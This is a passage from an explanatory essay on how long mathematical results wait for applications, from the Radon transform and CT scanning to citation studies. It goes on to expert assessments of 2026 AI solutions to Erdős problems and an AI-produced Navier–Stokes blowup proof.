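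The statisticians Harald Cramér and Herman Wold solved a version of the problem in 1936. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell faced it again in 1956, because his antennas could pick up only the total signal from a narrow strip of sky. His method treats a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. When we add up the brightness along parallel lines, the light and dark stripes cancel out in every pattern except those whose stripes run parallel to the lines. Each scanning direction therefore gives the strength of the patterns with stripes in that direction, and combining enough directions gives the whole picture.

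Allan Cormack came to the problem while filling in as a hospital physicist. In his Nobel lecture, *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It*, Cormack (1979) recalled that he was the only nuclear physicist in Cape Town when the Groote Schuur Hospital lost its physicist. South African law required someone qualified to supervise the use of radioactive isotopes, so he spent a day and a half there each week in the first half of 1956. He watched the staff plan radiotherapy with charts that treated the body as uniform, and realised that they needed a map of how strongly each part of it absorbed radiation. Physicists had been measuring the absorption of X-rays for over 60 years, so he assumed that one of them had already solved the problem, but he found no solution in the literature.

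He worked on it now and then for about six years. In 1963, with an undergraduate's help, he tested his method by passing a gamma-ray beam 5 mm wide through a disc of aluminium and clear plastic, which represented a skull, soft tissue and two tumours. The calculated values agreed well with the true ones, but the test was much easier than a real scan because aluminium absorbs about three times as strongly as the plastic, and the contrast between a tumour and healthy tissue is far smaller.

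Cormack published the work in 1963 and 1964 and got "virtually no response". Only three people asked for a copy of the 1963 paper, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. The request he found most interesting came from a Swiss centre for avalanche research. The method would have worked on snow if the source or the detector could be placed underneath it. He thought little more about the subject until the early 1970s, when he learned of Radon's paper. At about the same time he learned of work by Cramér and Wold and by Bracewell, and of related research in electron microscopy and optics.

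Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, began work on his scanner in the late 1960s without knowing about Radon or Cormack. The Nobel Prize's *With a little help from my friends* explains that he planned to keep a detector pointing at the source of the rays and feed its readings to a computer. Doctors in London first used the machine on a patient in October 1971. It took 160 parallel readings at each of 180 angles, 28,800 in all, and produced a picture of 80 by 80 cells, so the computer had to solve the four-cell puzzle with 6,400 unknowns. Hounsfield's program started with a guess for every cell, added up the cells along each line, and adjusted them until the sums roughly matched the readings. It did not use Radon's formula, but manufacturers later switched to a faster method that is closer to Radon's and Bracewell's.

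Doctors saw the machine's value from the start, according to Healthcare in Europe's *100th birthday of Sir Godfrey Newbold Hounsfield*. In 1979 Cormack and Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the "development of computer assisted tomography" (Nobel Assembly, *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1979*, 1979). Radon had died in 1956, the year Bracewell published his method and Cormack began work on his own.

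### What caused the delay

The first patient scan came 54 years after Radon's paper, but for at least 30 of those years nobody could have built a scanner. Electronic computers that could store a program first ran in the late 1940s. Hounsfield's program needed several passes through his readings. One pass takes about 2.3 million additions, and a person adding one number every five seconds, day and night, would need more than four months to finish it. Photographic film was also too crude to measure small differences in a beam's strength, and suitable electronic detectors arrived at about the same time as the computers.

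That leaves about 20 years in which connecting Radon's paper with the problem could have made a difference. Knowing of the paper would have saved Cormack some time between 1956 and 1963, though he would still have needed a way to handle noisy data. After 1963 a solution was in print in English, in an applied physics journal, with a supporting experiment, but no manufacturer took it up. Hounsfield then built his scanner without it. If Cormack had found Radon's paper in 1956, patients would probably have had the scanner a few years earlier at most. It would have helped more if someone with the money to build a machine had read Cormack's work.

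AI could shorten the search for existing mathematics. Radon published his formula in German, in the proceedings of a Saxon academy, under a title that means "On the determination of functions from their integrals along certain manifolds". Someone looking for work on X-rays or absorption had little chance of finding it. A language model can match a problem to a theorem written in other terms or another language, and AI systems have already found forgotten solutions to some of Erdős's problems this way. Such a system could also have led Cormack to Bracewell's paper, which came out the year Cormack started.

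But a better search would not have supplied the missing computers and detectors, and doctors would still have had to try the machine on patients. Missing equipment has also delayed the use of some theories in physics. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes papers that went unused for decades until experimenters had the technique to apply them.

### How long other results waited

For *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011), the mathematician Peter Rowlett asked members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for little-known cases of mathematics that became useful later. One of the seven they supplied was Riemann's geometry. Four of the others give some idea of how much the delays vary:

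| Mathematics | Later use | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Topology, the study of shape without distance (Euler, 1735) | DNA research, mobile-phone coverage (1990s) | 255 years |
| Probability (Cardano, mid-1500s) | Modern insurance (from the 1700s) | 150 years or more |
| Quaternions, a four-part kind of number (Hamilton, 1843) | Computer graphics, robotics | 150 years |
| Hilbert space, a general theory of spaces of functions (1900s) | Quantum mechanics (1920s) | 20 years |

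These figures depend heavily on which events we choose as the start and end. Cardano was a gambler who wanted to understand dice, so probability was useful to somebody from the beginning. Hilbert space grew out of a century of work on the series of sines and cosines that Joseph Fourier had used to study heat. Rowlett also asked only for successes, so his collection has the same selection problem as the story of Riemann and Einstein.

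In another of his cases, an engineer used a sphere packing decades before anyone proved that it was the densest possible. In the 1970s Gordon Lang designed a modem that treated each signal as a point in eight-dimensional space. Noise moves the point a little, so each signal needs a sphere of empty space around it, and packing the spheres tightly lets the modem send more information. Lang used an arrangement called E8, which was good enough for the modem whether or not a denser one existed. Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane proved in 1979 that no sphere in eight dimensions can touch more than 240 others of the same size, which is the number each sphere touches in E8. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that no eight-dimensional packing is denser than E8.

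Rowlett mentions the most familiar example, number theory in cryptography, only in passing. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA system, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public number but only someone who knows its two prime factors can decrypt it. Take the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. To send the number 4, we cube it and divide by 33, which leaves remainder 31. The receiver uses the two primes to work out the decrypting power, 7, then raises 31 to that power, divides by 33 and gets remainder 4. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them from their product. Decryption works because of a theorem that Euler published in 1763, 214 years before RSA, but for most of that time nobody needed to send secrets between computers.

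### What citations can measure

Some researchers have used citations to follow many results at once. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles and measured how many citation steps separate them. If a patent cites an engineering paper, which cites a physics paper, which cites a mathematics paper, the engineering paper is at distance 1 and the mathematics paper at distance 3. They found that such chains connect 80% of papers with at least one citation to a later patent, usually in two to four steps. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reported that patents cite mathematics directly less often than any other field, but that mathematics has substantial indirect links to patents.

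The 80% figure is a generous measure of influence. If ten later papers cite each paper, four steps can lead to as many as 10,000 papers, and one patent citing any of them is enough to link it to the original. Authors may also cite a paper for background without using anything from it. The ranking of mathematics is more informative because it fits the histories of Riemann's geometry and Hilbert space, which reached engineers through physics.

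Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that other researchers took up only after long neglect. They studied 22 million papers from 1900 to 2011 that had been cited at least once. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They measured how far the actual count fell below the line each year and divided that gap by the year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum of the results is the paper's beauty coefficient. A paper that has no citations until it is ten years old, and gets 10 that year, scores 45. If the 10 citations come when it is 20 years old instead, it scores 95. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores 0.

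The scores ran continuously from low to very high, with no gap between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties". Mathematics had the fourth-largest share of papers in the top 0.1% of any subject category, but this ranking favours large fields and doesn't measure how likely a mathematics paper is to sleep. The ten highest-scoring mathematics papers took between 37 and 105 years to awaken. The researchers defined the awakening as the year when the count was furthest below the line.

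One of the ten is Jean Leray's 1934 paper on viscous fluids, with an awakening in 1995, although specialists in fluid equations had been building on it for decades. Another is Johan Jensen's 1906 paper on convex functions, with an awakening in 2006. Textbooks had taught Jensen's inequality for most of the century, but people who used it seldom cited the original. The coefficient therefore measures when a paper became widely cited, which can be long after its contents became useful.

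For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields, which might suggest that an outsider usually has to discover a neglected paper. Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021) tested that idea in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, using 36,847 late-recognised papers from a larger database. They paired each one with a "prince", the paper that later authors most often cited alongside it, from within five years of the start of its late recognition. In the pairs with the highest impact, the two papers tended to belong to the same field. These findings can both be true if a specialist first draws attention to a paper and outsiders then cite it. Miura and colleagues also could not predict which citation would start a paper's late recognition from how unusual the citation's combination of fields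 was.

Most papers that are neglected at first stay neglected. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) traced 7.2 million publications and found that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming widely cited later. The chance may be higher in mathematics, because mathematicians cite older work more, but it would have to be much higher before early neglect became a hopeful sign.

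Studies of patents often cover too short a period to detect a delay like Radon's. Papers from European Research Council projects funded between 2007 and 2016 were cited in patent applications after an average of 3.7 years, according to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). That average includes only citations already made, and 60% of the projects had none. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) includes mathematics among its six fields, but all its papers date from 2014 to 2023. A similar study of the decade after 1917 would have found no application of Radon's work.

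Even a much longer study would miss uses that leave no citation. Hounsfield could not cite papers he had never heard of. Engineers learn Fourier's methods from textbooks or use software that already includes them, and lawyers choose many of a patent's references to define what the patent covers. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model trained to match patents with papers by the similarity of their text. This can suggest links that nobody cited, though similar wording doesn't prove that one led to the other. The method also can't match work that is kept secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same system as RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997.

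## The Erdős problems: telling major solutions from minor ones

Citations take years to build up, so mathematicians have had to judge the AI results of 2026 by reading them. They have had the most practice with the problems of Paul Erdős, whose coin-tossing argument gave the bound on party sizes. Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed questions throughout them, often offering money for an answer. Some were curiosities and others were central to their fields. AI systems have now solved some of each, and experts have had to explain why some solutions matter much more than others.

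### Why the problems suit AI

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing the problems on a website in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Most come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in many other areas. In May, Bloom told Physics World that he knew of nothing interesting AI had done in category theory, a much more abstract field (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). Many Erdős problems also take only a sentence or two to state, so anyone can give a chatbot hundreds of them without first explaining a theory.

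Some Erdős problems had led to many papers, while others had gone unread in an old article. According to Sawhney and Sellke (2025) in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, "open" on Bloom's site meant roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems.

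It was easy to mistake an old solution for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that AI had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a paper of 1977. The two friends had better luck on 4 January with problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. By February AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, but mostly by finding existing solutions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

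### The Aletheia sweep

People usually announce their successes and keep quiet about their failures, so these stories don't show how often AI succeeds. Google DeepMind therefore ran its system Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia has one component that writes a proof, one that looks for mistakes and one that makes corrections. They repeat this until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, described how mathematicians then graded the answers. The final counts come from the team's later paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026):

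| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker approved | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Of those 13, already in the literature | 9 |
| Of those 13, apparently new | 4 |

Fifty of Aletheia's answers were valid proofs, but they relied on an interpretation of the problem that Erdős did not intend and that often made it trivial.

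For five of the nine old solutions, Aletheia itself found the published answer. For the other four, it produced its own argument, and the reviewers later found an earlier one. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answered problem 1089, apparently by accident. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for choosing China's entrants to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The team counted five new solutions in early February but only four by March, and warned that someone might still find earlier versions of those four.

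Feng and colleagues concluded that obscurity, more than difficulty, had kept these problems open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that Feng and colleagues' 13 out of 700 should not be treated as a success rate. The 13 include both new proofs and old ones, and nobody knows how many of the 700 were actually unsolved.

To discourage exaggeration, Feng and colleagues proposed grading AI results on two scales. The scale for autonomy has three levels: H for mainly human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work by AI. The scale for significance runs from 0 to 4:

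- 0: negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise
- 1: new, but not enough for a research paper
- 2: publishable in a reputable journal
- 3: a major advance, worthy of one of the top five general mathematics journals
- 4: a landmark of its generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The team graded three of the new solutions A0 and the fourth, to problem 1051, A1. The significance scale is coarse, because level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, and it depends on journal editors' taste. Even so, it shows that a correct answer to a question open for decades can be as minor as a student exercise. In March the team knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3.

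### The unit distance problem

That changed within three months. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging 25 points in a 5 by 5 grid, with neighbours one unit apart, gives 40 such pairs. If we shrink the grid until a chess knight's move has length 1, there are 48, one for each pair of points a knight's move apart.

A chess knight moves one step in one direction and two at right angles to it, so the square of the length of its move is 1² + 2² = 5. Larger grids allow distances that occur in more directions. For example, the distance √1105 occurs in many directions because 1105 is the sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²). In a 100 by 100 grid, 98,176 pairs of points are √1105 steps apart, while only 19,800 pairs are neighbours.

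Erdős proved that the most common distance in a grid of n points occurs at least n^(1 + c/log log n) times, where c is a positive constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no other arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of unit distances is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was much higher, at a constant times n^(4/3).

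On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and gave their opinions of it (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*).

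The construction treats each grid point as a complex number a + bi, so two points are one unit apart if their difference has size 1. We can make numbers of size 1 by factoring primes. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) in this number system, and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1. The prime 13 splits in the same way, and combining the two primes gives more numbers of size 1. But each extra prime makes the denominators larger, so we need a larger grid. This is essentially Erdős's construction, which keeps one number system and uses more and more primes.

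The model did the opposite, keeping a fixed set of primes and changing the number system:

- It used a sequence of larger and larger number systems, known as number fields. In the right fields, a single ordinary prime splits into more and more factors. The mathematicians' simplified proof uses the prime 101.
- Each pair of factors offers another choice, so the choices multiply, and the number of elements of size 1 can grow exponentially with the dimension of the field.
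- Two things could cancel this gain. The numbers in a larger field may be spread more thinly, and they may factor into primes in more than one way. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build an infinite sequence of fields in which both losses grow slowly enough for the gain to win.
- Finally, we take the numbers in such a field up to a fixed size and plot them as points in the plane.

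The gain is too small to see in any drawing. The simplified proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reached 2. Within a week, Will Sawin, one of the nine, raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*).

Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered this one. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, which would put it at level 3 on the DeepMind scale. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had complained in February that people were overhyping every AI result, called this the first autonomous result he found exciting in itself.

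Bloom was more reserved. He asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and gave "a moderated yes". They had learned that deep number theory has more to contribute to such questions than they had suspected. But the disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, which limits how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Their counterexample works for real numbers, but the conjecture for whole numbers remained open. Sawin tried to extend the method to the number of different distances in the plane and to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

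### Problem 1196

Experts praised another solution that spring for a different reason. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are at least x, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had proved the best previous upper limit, about 1.399.

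In April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, and its output suggested the method that Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) developed in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. We start with a large number and repeatedly divide it by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime. From 12, we divide by 3 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44%, and by 2 or by 4 with probability log 2/log 12, or 28% each. Every number we reach divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from the chain. The chances of visiting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. For a suitable choice of starting numbers, the chance of visiting a member a is at least 1/(a log a), apart from a small error, so the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set is at most about 1, as the conjecture requires.

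Specialists had usually begun by restating the problem in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept the original terms, but Terence Tao said in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that its solution implicitly connected whole numbers with probability in a new way. Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", stronger praise than he had given earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

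The method was immediately useful for other problems. Alexeev and colleagues also used it to settle another conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the subject. The method also gave a shorter proof of a theorem Lichtman had already proved. By the standard Gowers applied to Erdős's coin-tossing argument, this usefulness matters a great deal. The unit distance problem was much better known, but its solution mainly combined tools that number theorists already had.

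### What impressed the experts

Experts cared more about who had tried to solve a problem, and how hard they had tried, than about its age. Problem 397 dated from 1980 but turned out to be at the level of a school contest. Experts looked at the number of papers and partial results, and sometimes at the prize. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for settling the unit distance conjecture, and he later raised the prize to $500.

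They also valued surprise, but the two surprises in the unit distance result are not equally strong evidence of significance. The first is that it disproved a conjecture almost everyone had believed. This partly reflects a shared mistake, and Gowers admitted that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. The second is that the proof used advanced number theory to answer a question about points in a plane. This is stronger evidence, because it gives mathematicians a new place to look for methods.

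A new method mattered even more, but it is harder to recognise. The model's paper on unit distances left out closely related earlier work, as Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained. A reader who didn't know that work could easily credit the model with old ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warned in *FrontierMath Erdős* that experts may need time to tell a significant idea from repackaged existing work. Experts already had little time for this before OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026.

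Links to other questions are the most reliable of these signs, because people can check them by using the result. They also take the longest to appear, although the first paper on problem 1196 already contained several applications. For unit distances, the sum-product result came later.

### Is a hard problem an important one?

Hardy separated depth from difficulty, and the Erdős problems give good reasons to do so. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most of them are individual problems whose solutions need not have wider implications. A problem can also stay unsolved for reasons that have little to do with its content. Wood believed that the nine mathematicians could have found the unit distance counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. According to Bloom, a single person would have needed time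 for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in generalising the old construction, and enough number theory to finish.

Even someone with all of these would have seen no sign that larger number systems would help, because replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives essentially the same bound, as Sawin showed. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger fields, but found the idea too daunting to pursue. AI systems can spend longer on unpromising ideas. The system described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) later reached the same central construction using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, although the people who set it the problem already knew that a counterexample existed.

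Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For unit distances, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", followed by hints to generalise the known construction and try larger and larger number fields. He guessed that this list was fairly short. He expected a much longer one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's near-complete solution of the distinct distances problem, which is to find the fewest different distances n points can have. Their proof brought unexpected tools into geometry, and others used them to solve many more problems.

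Bloom replied to people who dismissed the Erdős problems that mathematicians had studied many of them intensively for decades and had invented fruitful techniques along the way. If strong mathematicians have tried every known method on a problem and failed, a solution probably needs something new. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI applied this reasoning by choosing 68 open conjectures before testing AI models on them. Bloom selected those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. With one attempt and $300 for each conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two and four other models settled none. Further attempts with Astra, often with more money, brought the total to five.

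Astra disproved one of the five, problem 74, in all six attempts, once for $47, so expert opinion about a problem's difficulty was a poor guide to how hard it would be for AI. Erdős posed another of the five, problem 1, in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them must have a different sum. Powers of two work, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, which Astra disproved. Bloom has since found what he considers a more natural way to describe the argument, but Adamczewski and Bloom wrote in September that mathematicians had yet to digest any of the five solutions properly.

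Bloom's reply is strongest when applied to the approach people actually tried. Most people who worked on the unit distance conjecture had probably tried to prove it by lowering the upper limit. Their failure was weak evidence about how hard a counterexample would be to find, since few had looked for one, but it was much better evidence that lowering the limit requires new ideas. In 2025, *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* tried to explain why every earlier method had stopped at n^(4/3). The counterexample did not lower that limit, and when Senger wrote in late May 2026, the true exponent could still be anywhere from about 1.014 to 1.333. Whoever lowers the upper figure may well have to invent the geometric tools that Bloom had hoped to see.

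## The Navier–Stokes problem: a prize question answered, and what it means for real fluids

AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem with a counterexample, as it had the unit distance problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI showed that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. That answered the prize question, but many specialists had wanted to know whether this can happen without an external force. They learned the answer ten weeks later. Engineers kept using the equations as before, with good reason.

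### What the equations describe

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time. The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side lists the forces on each unit of mass:

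- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the acceleration of the fluid as it moves to a place where the velocity is different. In a steady stream that narrows, nothing changes at any fixed point, but the water still speeds up as it enters the narrow part. If it moves at 2 m/s and the speed rises by 0.5 m/s with every metre, the water accelerates at 1 m/s².
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure, where p is the pressure divided by the density.
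- νΔu is the effect of viscosity, the friction between neighbouring parts of the fluid that move at different speeds. It evens out the differences. For water ν is about 10⁻⁶ m²/s.
- f is the external force.

The equation ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out of it.

The term (u·∇)u makes the equations hard. In a vortex of width L where the fluid moves at speed U, this term is roughly U²/L and the viscous term is roughly νU/L². Their ratio, UL/ν, is the Reynolds number, and viscosity matters less as this number grows. If the vortex shrinks to half its width while its speed doubles, the Reynolds number stays the same, so viscosity becomes no stronger relative to the other term. The kinetic energy is proportional to U²L³, so it falls by half. The vortex could repeat this step infinitely many times without running out of energy. Each step would take about a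 quarter as long as the one before, so all of them would fit into a finite time.

This rough calculation shows only that friction and energy do not rule out a blowup. Somebody still had to find a flow that behaves this way, or prove that none exists. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but he could not show that those solutions stay smooth.

### The four options

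Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem. It allows a solver to prove any one of four claims:

| Option | Claim | Space | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever | Infinite in all directions | None |
| B | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever | Repeating, like a screen whose opposite edges join | None |
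| C | For some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution lasts for ever | Infinite in all directions | Allowed |
| D | For some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution lasts for ever | Repeating | Allowed |

In A and C the starting flow also has to fade quickly with distance, and the fluid's total energy has to stay finite.

Options C and D allow a force because the full equations contain one. If the equations fail under a smooth force, they fail even though everything we put into them was well behaved. The force must have derivatives of every order, which rules out counterexamples that push the fluid infinitely hard. Allowing a force makes a counterexample easier to find, just as leaving it out of A and B makes smoothness easier to prove. As a result, A and C could both be true, if fluids left alone always stay smooth and some fluids under a force do not.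 OpenAI's proof of C and D therefore leaves A and B open.

### Stacked layers

Most specialists worked without an external force. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. They used the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscous term, and found what looked like a blowup at the wall. Computer-assisted proofs then became the main approach. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University in Madrid, took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, designed blowups by hand, using an external force.

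Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, outlined their method:

- Start with a smooth flow and a smooth force that together satisfy the equations.
- Shortly before the planned moment of blowup, add a much finer ripple to the flow. Choose it so that it nearly satisfies the equations by itself, which means that the force needs only a tiny change.
- Let the ripple grow until it is strong enough to act as the main flow for a still finer ripple.
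- Repeat this infinitely often, closer and closer to the chosen moment.

In a shorter post, Tao (2026) explained that the larger flow amplifies each ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the larger flow. The velocity can therefore grow without limit even though each addition to the force is small.

The additions are small but also very fine, which makes it hard to keep the total force smooth. Suppose layer k adds a wave to the force with 10ᵏ ripples per unit of length. Each derivative multiplies the wave's size by about 10ᵏ. If the wave's height is 10^(−1.5k), the heights add up to a finite total. So do the first derivatives, which shrink like 10^(−0.5k). But the second derivatives grow like 10^(0.5k), so the total force has no second derivative. If the height is 10^(−k²) instead, the m-th derivatives are about 10^(mk−k²). These shrink quickly once k is larger than m, so the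 total force has derivatives of every order.

In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved that the Euler equations blow up under a rough force, one with a first derivative but no second. They later proved blowup with a smooth force for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material, but they had not done so for the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations.

### 7 and 8 September

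As late as June, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that new results challenged AI's promise for this problem and suggested a more human path. Shortly before midnight on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released proofs of blowup with a smooth force for three sets of equations: the porous-medium equation, the Boussinesq equation (for a fluid in which lighter parts rise and heavier parts sink) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. They had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with extensive help from AI models, and had checked the proofs in Lean. Tao thought an extension to Navier–Stokes looked very feasible in the near future.

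OpenAI announced a proof about 12 hours later. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents received options A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D. As an easier exercise, nearly 100 agents looked for a blowup in the Euler equations, and in about 50 hours they found one that needs no external force. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of option C on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Sébastien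 Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

The two sides disagree about credit. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with its models. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of that work, and later said it was impossible for Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months to have influenced its system, according to Smithsonian Magazine. However, its first announcement had not ruled out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

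### How OpenAI's flow blows up

OpenAI's main flow is a single vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, set out how fast it changes. Write τ for the time left before the blowup and h for a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Then, apart from constant factors,

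- the vortex has width τ^(1/2) and length τ^(1/2−h)
- the fluid moves inward at speed τ^(−1/2)
- it moves around and along the axis at speed τ^(−1/2−h)

The energy of the core is roughly the speed squared times the volume, or τ^(−1−2h) × τ × τ^(1/2−h) = τ^(1/2−3h). The exponent is positive, so the energy shrinks to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. When τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the width falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises by a little over 100, and the energy falls by a factor of at least 75. The vortex stretches very slowly into the shape that OpenAI compared to spaghetti. Its ratio of length to width grows like τ^(−h), so even with h at its upper limit, τ has to fall by a factor of about 10³⁰ for the ratio to double.

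Such a vortex does not satisfy the equations exactly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how OpenAI dealt with the error. After many small corrections to the vortex, the error has two parts. One is large, but rapid pulses added to the flow can cancel it. The other vanishes faster than any power of τ. OpenAI then defined the external force as the remaining error.

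The remaining error makes a smooth force because it is so flat near the point of blowup. The function e^(−1/x) is flat in the same way near zero, falling from about 0.00005 at x = 0.1 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = 0.01. If we set it to 0 for x ≤ 0, it has derivatives of every order, and they are all 0 at x = 0 even though the function is not zero for any positive x.

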